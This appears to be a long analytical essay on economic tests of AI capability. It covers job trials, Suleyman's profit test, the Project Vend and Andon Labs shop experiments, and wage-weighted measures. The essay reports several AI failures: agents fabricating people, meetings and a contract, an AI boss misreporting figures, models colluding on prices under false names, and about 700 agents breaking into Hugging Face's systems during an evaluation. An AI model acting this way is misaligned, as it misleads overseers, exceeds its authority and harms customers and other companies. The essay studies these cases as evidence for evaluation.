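Suppose the call-centre machine makes a disastrous mistake in one call out of 5,000, such as giving a stranger access to a customer's account, and each such mistake costs the company $20,000. The machine takes 40 calls a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days. It has about a 15 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake in that month, so the manager will most likely see nothing wrong. Even over three months, the chance is only about 38 per cent.

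Managers also risk hiring a human operator with the same hidden weakness, but then only one person makes the mistake. If a machine passed its trial, the company would probably want to run many copies of it, all with the same weakness. A hundred copies would take 80,000 calls a month and make the mistake about 16 times, at a cost of $320,000.

Anthropic has acted on a similar worry. According to Buteau, Mann told No Priors that the company had held back a consumer product that could operate a computer, because it couldn't yet trust the agent not to expose passwords or do something irreversible. Such an agent could be useful on most days and still be a bad hire. Ng's judge can test for such failures, for instance by having an actor ask for somebody else's password, but will find only the ones the judge thinks of.

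An employer's early verdict can also prove wrong. In 2024, Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that it would replace hundreds of customer-service jobs with an AI chatbot. A year later, after customers had complained about the quality of the service, it quietly started hiring people again, according to the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The complaints could have begun in the first few weeks, so the case doesn't show that a one-month trial would have missed the problem.

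### Neither test has a published result

Nobody appears to have published, by October 2026, a run of either test as specified. Ng wrote about a competition that had yet to be organised, and Mann described a hypothetical trial. According to Buteau, the unattended work that Mann reported from customers in his 2025 No Priors interview was several hours of programming. A month of calls would have been very different work. Klarna's use of a chatbot doesn't count as an economic Turing test, since the company knew from the start that it was using a machine.

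Mann gave one figure from customer service, saying that Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, resolves 82 per cent of customers' requests without a human. Intercom is a partner of Anthropic, and Lenny's Podcast lists Fin among the episode's sponsors, so the figure would need independent confirmation. It also isn't enough to tell whether a manager would hire Fin as an operator, because that depends on how many requests human operators pass on to somebody else and how much harm Fin does when it gets a request wrong.

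A company can hire a machine for part of a job. Klarna's chatbot still answers most of the basic questions, while a growing number of freelance workers take the complicated ones. If a manager had tried the chatbot as an ordinary operator, expected to handle every kind of call, it might well have failed Mann's test even though it could deal with most of the calls. Mann's test gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so the result wouldn't show this partial ability.

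## Tests by profit: can an AI earn money on its own?

Mann's manager and Ng's judge both give the AI work to do. In Mustafa Suleyman's modern Turing test, the AI gets $100,000 and has to find its own way to turn it into $1 million. The result depends only on how much money the AI has at the end, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work.

### Suleyman's instruction

Suleyman proposed the test in 2023, in his book *The Coming Wave* and in a column for MIT Technology Review. The AI's instruction in the column, as quoted by the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, is to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" from a $100,000 investment. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman allows a person to approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the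 documents, but the AI has to do the rest. When he restated the test in January 2026, he added that the AI must make the money legally.

The $1 million in the instruction could mean sales or profit. An AI that bought $100,000 of stock, sold it at cost and did this ten times would have $1 million in sales but no profit. The stricter reading, in which the AI ends up with $1 million in the bank, fits Suleyman's talk of turning $100,000 into $1 million.

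He writes in the column that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such", but whether it can have a meaningful impact on the world. He calls a system that can do this "artificial capable intelligence" and distinguishes it from AGI. But according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), he also told Bloomberg that passing Turing's test in conversation shows nothing about a system's ability to plan ahead, "which is key to human intelligence". So he seems to regard earning money as evidence of at least one part of intelligence.

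Before the column appeared, a writer, Jackson Fall, had given GPT-4 a $100 budget and told it to act as an entrepreneur. According to Information Age, GPT-4 advised him to buy a cheap web address and set up a site linking to sellers of eco-friendly products. Suleyman's test requires much more, because the AI must also carry out the plan.

In June 2023, Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. In December 2025, he again expected a pass within two years, according to notes on a podcast interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). Two months later, he told the Financial Times that models would pass during 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). No developer appears to have announced a pass by early October 2026.

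### Wages, profits and luck

A wage is an agreed price for work, so a restaurant's bookkeeper earns hers by keeping the books correctly, even if the restaurant loses money that year. The owner may work just as hard and make no profit because a rival has opened next door. Profit also depends on capital, since a good shopkeeper with $1,000 can't buy as much stock as an equally good one with $100,000.

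Suleyman fixes the starting capital, but his target makes luck more important. To grow tenfold in six months, a business has to grow by an average of about 47 per cent a month. Few careful strategies can do this, so the test gives an AI a reason to gamble.

An AI with no commercial skill could pass by gambling. A fair bet, in which gains and losses balance out on average, would give it a 10 per cent chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. An unskilled online seller would probably face worse odds because of fees and unsold stock. If the AI spent everything on one novelty toy with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a craze and returning ten times the money, a single run would almost certainly fail, but the developer could try again.

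| Independent runs | Chance of at least one pass if each run has a 1% chance | Chance if each run has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The 63 per cent is 1 minus the chance that all 100 runs fail, which is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. If the failed runs lose everything, the developer spends $10 million and gets back $1 million on average, a loss of $9 million. If one run succeeded, the developer could still truthfully announce that its AI had turned $100,000 into $1 million.

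A tester can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing every result. With 20 runs, the toy strategy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three times or more, so three passes would be good evidence of skill. This assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of the same model might all choose the same toy, and a single craze would then make them all pass. Starting the runs in different months and assigning them different kinds of product would help.

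Critics also object that most people would fail the test, because most adults given $100,000 wouldn't turn it into $1 million within a few months. Nobody would conclude that these adults lacked human-level intelligence. Nilsson's test only requires a machine to do a job acceptably, whereas Suleyman's requires a return that very few successful shopkeepers ever achieve. Failing Suleyman's test is therefore weak evidence that an AI is less capable than a person.

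A human control group would make the result easier to interpret. The tester could give 20 experienced online sellers the same money and deadline as the 20 AI runs. Perhaps one seller or none would pass, so the tester should also compare the final balances. A typical balance of $130,000 for the AI runs and $90,000 for the sellers would be informative even though both are far below the target. The comparison would also account for a good or bad year in retail.

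### A shop in an office fridge

Nobody seems to have run the test this way. The closest experiments come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems by having them run businesses. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

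Claudius depended on people for much of the rest. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails couldn't reach real suppliers.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

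Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius agreed, announced it would end discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

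On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee told it that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family home in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. It eventually noted down an imaginary meeting with security, at which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and then went back to selling snacks.

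Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The problem might not have shown up in the shop's accounts, but a manager deciding whether to keep the agent on would want to know about it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and by the end of this phase it had few losing weeks.

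Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

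Claudius still needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and checked purchases before any money left the account. They also stepped in when Claudius and Cash were about to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

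Reporters at the Wall Street Journal ran their own trial in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters had set out to manipulate it, so the trial is better evidence of whether people could cheat the agent than of how it would do with ordinary customers. Suleyman's AI would have to deal with both manipulative and ordinary customers, because anyone can write to an online shop.

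### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where a business can go bankrupt without costing anyone money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and handle problems such as late deliveries. The main score is the average of five runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but one very good run can still raise the score a lot.

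The scores have improved with newer models. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in August Andon Labs published results from a version in which several models compete with each other for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs had earlier estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, but that was for a machine without these competitors, so Opus 5 did better than the gap between the figures suggests.

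The models in this competition could email each other under false names, and they began to coordinate their prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real shopkeepers who agreed on a minimum price would generally be breaking US competition law. Suleyman's added word "legally" matters because an AI could improve its score in a profit test by cheating customers or fixing prices. To detect this, a tester would have to read the AI's messages as well as its bank statements.

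### A real shop with $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna started with $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and told Luna to build a profitable business. Luna stocked the shop with books, candles, food and greeting cards.

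By mid-September, the shop had a little over $60,000 left, according to the German retail news site etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue had come to about $20,000, and using Claude had cost about as much. Entrepreneur describes the shop as "down $62,000" after four months, which is probably a mistake for "down to". Sales were about $4,000 a month, less than the rent alone.

The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. If the revenue went into the same account, Luna's budget covered about $60,000 of expenses. Five months' rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately. Anyone running Suleyman's test would need to decide beforehand which costs count, including whether to count the cost of the AI.

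Luna made some plainly bad choices. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the normal price was $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that customers had to order by phone from Luna even with a clerk standing at the counter, and that when a reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The Retail Owners Institute quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that Luna can do each necessary task, but that "maybe there's something more strategic" missing.

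Without a comparable shop run by a person, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Many new shops lose money in their first five months, and this one had a high rent. But newspaper and television coverage also brought in visitors that an ordinary shop wouldn't get. A physical shop is also a harder way to multiply money than the online business Suleyman had in mind.

Luna was a lenient employer. It approved every request for time off, so the shop sometimes had to close for lack of staff, and it issued no warnings for 27 late arrivals. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson welcomes its kindness to employees, but etailment reports that more ruthless models made more profit in the company's tests. Those models would score higher on a profit test, though employees might well prefer to work for Luna.

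Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers without human help. Mona was worse at ordering food. Willison (2026) reports that it bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

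### How much help is too much?

The title of Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* overstates Luna's independence. The founders signed the lease, and employees do all the physical work. According to Slashdot, one clerk said "It's almost like I'm running the store" and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. Another told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

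People also help with decisions. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Backlund says humans always supervise high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*.

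This supervision is sensible when an experiment affects real employees, but it makes the result harder to credit to the AI. Suleyman lets a person approve certain steps, and someone who rejects every bad idea can do much of the thinking. A tester could record each intervention and count its cost as a business expense. If an engineer spent five hours a week correcting Luna, at $100 an hour, the cost over five months would be about $11,000, more than half of the shop's sales.

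## Adding up jobs: what "half of paid work" would mean

Mann's trial covers one role at one company. To claim that AI can do half of all paid work, someone has to combine many such results into a single number. Nilsson's fraction counts every job once. Mann would instead weight jobs by money, which anyone could do with ordinary wage statistics.

### The wage-weighted share

The wage-weighted share is the total wages in occupations whose job test an AI passes, divided by the total wages in all occupations. An occupation's total wages are its number of workers multiplied by their average wage.

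Here is an invented economy with three occupations and 40 workers:

| Occupation | Workers | Average wage | Total wages | Share of wages | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 40% | 25% |
| B | 20 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | 20% | 25% |

An AI that passes only A scores 40 per cent by wages, 25 per cent by headcount and 33 per cent by Nilsson's method, since A is one of three occupations. An AI that passes only B also scores 40 per cent by wages, but it reaches half of paid work by headcount.

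Weighting by wages suits Mann's purpose because wages are a rough guide to how much employers value the work. Counting workers would be better for estimating how many people might lose their jobs. Both methods leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

A country has hundreds of occupations, and nobody is likely to run a trial of one to three months in each. A tester could instead choose occupations at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to its total wages. The percentage of trials that the AI passes would then estimate its wage-weighted share. If it passed 50 trials out of 100, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 600 trials. The tester should also choose the employers at random, because keeping a restaurant's books is easier than keeping a hospital's.

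### When the wages change

Suppose the AI that passes A is cheap, and A's ten workers accept a 60 per cent pay cut to keep their jobs. They now earn $40,000 each, or $400,000 in total, and all wages together come to $1.9 million. The AI's share drops from 40 per cent to 21 per cent, although its abilities have not changed.

Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people change what they buy as prices change. They can keep pricing the same basket of goods or update the basket. In a job test, a fixed basket uses the employment and wages of a chosen year, so the AI would still score 40 per cent. An updated basket uses the latest figures and gives 21 per cent.

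The computer scientist Julian Togelius argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024) that the changing value of work undermines economic definitions of AGI. If machines outperform people at most valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would farm and that others would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology could outperform people at the work they invent in response to it.

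A fixed basket deals with the fall in value, because the tester keeps counting the work at its old wage, but it doesn't address the prediction that people will always find work that machines can't do. Togelius supports this prediction with history, but the machines in that history were narrow. A combine harvester, for example, couldn't learn another job. If an AI could learn new occupations as quickly as people do, it could take up the new work too, and we can infer little from past machines about whether that will happen.

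Togelius also imagines taking a language model into the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It would be of little economic use there, since most people would be milking cows and harvesting wheat. The same model could therefore score highly in a modern economy and close to zero in a medieval one. This is a good reason not to treat the share of paid work a model can do as a direct measure of its intelligence. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know what AI could do to today's economy.

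Users of the forum LessWrong have argued about which basket to use. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, points out that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture. Yet it would be odd to say that farm machines now outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now a small part of the economy. ParrotRobot would therefore say that AI does most valuable work only if that remains true after the economy has adjusted, with more than half of GDP going to AI as income.

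Another user, robo, replied that this could hide an enormous change. Someone in 1800 who learned that mechanised farming and top hats would each make up a tiny share of the 2025 economy might conclude that neither would matter much. ParrotRobot answered that a fixed basket has its own problem, since ordinary software might gradually automate half of today's tasks in fifty years without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

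The invented economy supports robo's worry. If an AI does A's work for $10,000 a year per worker replaced, it earns $100,000. That is about 6 per cent of the new total of $1.6 million, with B and C unchanged. The cheaper the AI gets, the less it appears to matter by this measure, unless customers buy much more of what it produces.

A fixed basket is therefore better for tracking what AI can do, but it has to be recent. Brynjolfsson (2022) reports in *The Turing Trap* that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, and a basket from that year would omit those occupations. A tester could fix the basket for, say, five years and publish scores on both the old and new baskets when replacing it. "Half of the wages that US employers paid in 2025" is a clearer target than "half of paid work".

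### How far a computer could get

Ng's test includes only work that the subject can do through a computer. The share of jobs that people can do from home gives a rough idea of how much of the economy this covers. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average, so they account for 46 per cent of wages.

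The two economists used surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out an occupation if the answers met any of 15 conditions, such as working outdoors every day, operating vehicles as a very important part of the job, or using email less than once a month. They then combined the results with 2018 employment and wage figures. Nearly all computing and legal jobs qualified, compared with only 5 per cent of jobs for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners and none in construction.

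If these are the only jobs an AI without a body can do, it would score 46 per cent even if it passed every one of them, so it could not reach Mann's threshold of half without a robot. If it passed occupations that account for nine-tenths of those wages, it would score about 41 per cent.

But 46 per cent is close enough to half for the classification to matter. Dingel and Neiman count almost all teachers as able to work from home, including preschool teachers, whom a computer could hardly replace. Leaving teachers out would lower the share of jobs by about six percentage points, and the share of wages too. Their rules also exclude some work that a computer could do, such as the work of telephone operators and travel agents, although both economists thought people could do these jobs from home when they classified occupations by hand. Occupations excluded only because they involve working directly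 with the public account for another 6 per cent of wages. If a computer could do all of those, the maximum would be about 52 per cent.

The answer also depends on location. Jobs that people can do from home account for 66 per cent of wages in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, but 37 per cent in Las Vegas. In Mexico and Turkey, they make up less than a quarter of all jobs. An AI might therefore be able to do half of the paid work in Silicon Valley but far less than half of the world's.

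An updated basket would make the threshold even harder to reach. Suppose an AI passes all the US jobs that people can do from home, and wages in those jobs then fall by half while other wages stay the same. Those jobs' share of all wages would drop from 46 to 30 per cent, and the share going to work a computer can't do, such as plumbing and nursing, would rise.

### Most of the tasks, but not the job

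An AI that can't do a nurse's job may still write up the nurse's notes. Counting tasks instead of occupations would give it credit for this, and could greatly change the estimated share of paid work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but the radiologist's job has 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors.

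Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every necessary task. That work is older than today's language models, so it isn't a guide to what they can do. But the number of such occupations could stay low even as machines improve, then rise sharply with a small further improvement. Suppose that every occupation has 27 tasks, and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of being able to do any given one. If the chances are independent, it can do all 27 tasks in only about 25 per cent of occupations. At 99 per cent per task, it can do them all in 76 per cent. In reality, the failures would probably cluster, with physical tasks failing together for example, so more occupations would have no failures.

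Requiring an AI to do every task is also too strict, because a manager might keep a worker who is bad at something unimportant, and an employer can divide the work differently. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take up 90 per cent of the time of B's 20 workers. It can't do the rest, so it fails the job test and scores zero for B. But an employer who could gather the remaining work into two full-time jobs could do without 18 of the workers, whose wages make up 36 per cent of the invented economy's total. Gathering the work would be easy if it were a weekly meeting with each client, but much harder if it consisted of noticing, at unpredictable moments, that something had gone wrong.

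A report on AI's progress should therefore give the share of wages both by occupation and by task, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it. A large gap between the two shares would mean that employers could save a lot of labour by reorganising jobs, even though AI could replace few workers one for one.

### How soon would anything happen?

Mann uses half of paid work as a sign of transformative AI. The reasoning is plausible, because if employers could hire machines for jobs that account for half of all wages, many would have a strong financial reason to do so. But half is best understood as a convenient round number, since nothing in particular happens between 49 and 51 per cent.

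Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, deny that any such threshold would have an immediate economic effect. In a 2025 essay arguing that AGI is not a milestone, they contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which had unmistakably exploded and whose use quickly affected the course of the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor an immediate effect. Companies would still have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments would have to change the law. This process took decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

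Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to OpenAI's definition. As machines take over some tasks and make them cheaper, people will move to others, so "humans are a moving target". Togelius makes a similar argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why there need not be sudden mass unemployment.

In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan describes how factories adopted electricity. A steam engine had driven all the machines through gears and belts, and owners at first tried replacing it with an electric generator, which didn't work well. Electric power can go wherever it is needed, so owners could rearrange the factory around an assembly line, but learning to do this took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI agents used as "drop-in replacements" for workers to disappoint in the same way.

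This is a strong argument against reading much into a laboratory result, but Mann's test takes place in a real company. A machine that passes has worked there as a drop-in replacement for a month or more, and the manager wants to keep it. Somebody has built the product and connected it to the company's software. If machines did this in a fair sample of jobs covering half of all wages, much of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades would already be under way. The remaining delay could still be long, because one willing manager can't settle questions of liability or persuade a whole industry. And if the biggest gains come from reorganising companies, as they did with electricity, trials in existing jobs won't measure them.

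Narayanan thinks his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously, although he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The wage-weighted share would be a poor warning of such a change, because AI researchers earn a tiny part of a country's wages. An AI that could do their job and no other would score close to zero.

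### One worker or a whole firm

Mann's trial puts one machine into a company staffed by people. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay Google DeepMind published on 29 October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate, and not only on their individual skills. In a note about the project, Imas calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because companies compete as organisations.

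*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) sets out the mathematics. In its main example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills. A low score pulls this kind of average down sharply, which fits the example because a product with excellent code and useless instructions is not worth much. For a firm of coders, competence is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than their team.

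Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Workers gain by dividing up the work, but they lose time in meetings and misunderstand each other. If *c* is the workers' average coordination, the most productive firm size in the example is 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1. Coders and writers have a *c* of 0.75, so their most productive firm has six workers. At 0.95, the best size would be 34, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so a single giant AI firm could take over a market with enough demand. Copies of one AI model might reach this level because they can pass their complete working notes to each other and have no careers to protect.

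Imas and colleagues then add AI that matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. All 14 people in the example keep their jobs, but the wages of coders and writers fall by 30 per cent. The wages of the human coordinators, who are weak at both coding and writing but help others to work together, fall by 46 per cent. Employment figures would show nothing unusual. An updated basket would show a change, but partly in the wrong direction, because falling wages in the jobs that AI can do would reduce its score.

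In another version of the example, the AI's skills stay constant and only its coordination improves. When *c* reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. This happens well before *c* reaches 1, so it doesn't depend on a giant firm.

This is a serious problem for a threshold based on single jobs. The AI is no better at coding or writing after the collapse than before it, so it might pass much the same trials. For example, its share on a fixed basket could stay at 30 per cent while employment collapsed. Job trials do test some coordination, because an AI that ignored its colleagues for a month would probably not be hired, and management is a paid occupation. But a tester would have to give a hundred copies a project for a hundred people to find out whether they can work together.

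The example can't show that any of this will happen. Imas and colleagues describe their scenarios as "not empirical forecasts" and admit that the formula for output is "a little 'ad hoc'". The model compares economies that have already adjusted to a given level of AI, so it doesn't predict how long the adjustment takes. It could take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue instead that growth will be limited by how much of the AI's work people can check. If they are right, better coordination might just produce more unchecked work.

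There is some evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. The DeepMind paper cites a 2025 study in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation instead of doing their assigned tasks. The paper treats this as a breakdown, and for OpenAI it was. But the agents had set up their own message board and organised a joint attack without being asked, which suggests that they could already coordinate on a large scale, though not on what their developers wanted.

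### A bad target?

Brynjolfsson objects to the goal of replacing people. When machines can replace workers, he argues, the workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to the machines' owners. He calls this the Turing Trap. When machines instead help people do new things, the people remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains.

He also thinks replacement produces less value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of what makes us richer is new goods and services.

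A developer who tried to maximise the wage-weighted share could easily fall into this trap. An AI that replaces A's ten workers would score 40 per cent, while a tool that lets B's 20 workers do twice as much would score zero, even though it might be worth just as much to the economy. A well-known job test could influence developers just as published benchmarks do.

The best reply is that a measure doesn't have to be a target. Governments and unions need to know if machines are about to become good substitutes for workers, and Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power makes that warning more valuable. His Greek example is also less persuasive for an AI that could do every modern job, because Daedalus's machines only repeated what people already did, while modern jobs include inventing medicines and designing new products.

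In practice, replacing and helping workers are also hard to separate. A program that lets one accountant do the work of three helps that accountant, but the other two may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends largely on demand. Brynjolfsson notes that jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, yet airlines employed more pilots than before because so many more people wanted to fly. A job trial can show that a machine is able to do the work, but not how much more of it customers would buy at a lower price.

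## Must the worker pass as human?

In Mann's test, the manager learns that the worker is a machine only after deciding to hire it. Ng sees no need for the worker to fool anyone. People who discuss such tests often conflate three conditions.

In blind judgement, the person judging the work doesn't know whether a human or a machine did it. Concealment goes further, because the worker poses as a human to the manager, colleagues and customers. A machine that never claimed to be human can also go unnoticed because nobody asks.

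All three could happen in the broadband company's call centre. A supervisor who reads transcripts without names is judging blind, even if every caller knew which operators were machines. If the company introduces the machine as Daniel, with a photograph and an invented previous job, it is concealing that Daniel is a machine. If the staff list calls the machine only "Operator 14", and the machine would say what it was if asked, its colleagues may never find out.

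Nilsson's employment test requires none of these conditions, because a machine can do a job acceptably even when everyone knows it is a machine. Suleyman's test doesn't either, because its result is a bank balance, which doesn't depend on who reads it. Ng's comparison with a skilled professional would be fairer if the judge couldn't tell the two apart, but the machine doesn't have to pretend to be a person. Mann's test does require a blind judge, and that judge is also the manager who supervises the worker for a month or more. The manager can stay blind only if the worker's identity is concealed or the manager never asks about it.

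Over a month, someone is likely to ask whether the worker is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that AI systems should state what they are whenever a user asks directly, partly because a company can easily remove a label from a website or app. If the worker were built this way, one direct question from a manager would mean the test was no longer blind. A tester would have to check several times beforehand how the system answers. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers gave 16 models roles such as neurosurgeon and asked about their expertise in 50 separate conversations per role, because a model can answer differently each time.

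### What a label does to the verdict

People tend to rate the same work lower when they think a machine made it, which is the case for not telling evaluators whether the worker is a machine. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* summarises 16 experiments by Justin Berg, a management researcher at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues. About 27,000 people rated writing samples produced by ChatGPT. Telling them that AI was involved lowered the ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human, or as a person's collaborator, but nothing reliably reduced the effect.

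Those experiments ended in June 2024. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment on something closer to paid work, in which 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands judged three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some participants read that a marketing professional had written them, and the others that AI-powered marketing software had. On a five-point scale, the AI label lowered the ratings for creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.09 points, or 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). In the American sample alone, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

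The label had a larger effect on trust. It lowered participants' ratings of how far they trusted the author to write a good slogan by about 0.38 points, or 0.37 standard deviations. A manager deciding whether to hire someone is predicting their future work, so trust may matter more than ratings of past work.

Suppose a manager choosing whom to hire compares a person with an equally good machine, and her rating of each varies at random by one standard deviation. Without labels, she rates the machine higher half the time. If labelling the machine lowers its rating by 0.11 standard deviations, this falls to about 47 per cent, and with a penalty of 0.37 it falls to about 40 per cent. A label could therefore decide a close contest, but it wouldn't lead her to choose a bad worker over a much better machine.

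Not every experiment finds a penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. They saw a human author's name, Claude's name or no author. The average scores out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, and the differences could all be due to chance. The gap between the two labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, much the same as for the slogans, and the experiment was probably too small to detect a gap of that size. But the unlabelled stories scored lowest, which doesn't fit a simple bias against AI.

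People's ratings of work may also not reflect what they will pay for it. Nikolova and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson in which 654 Americans rated a story lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but were willing to pay just as much to read the ending. Employers also have money at stake, so ratings may exaggerate how much an AI label affects hiring.

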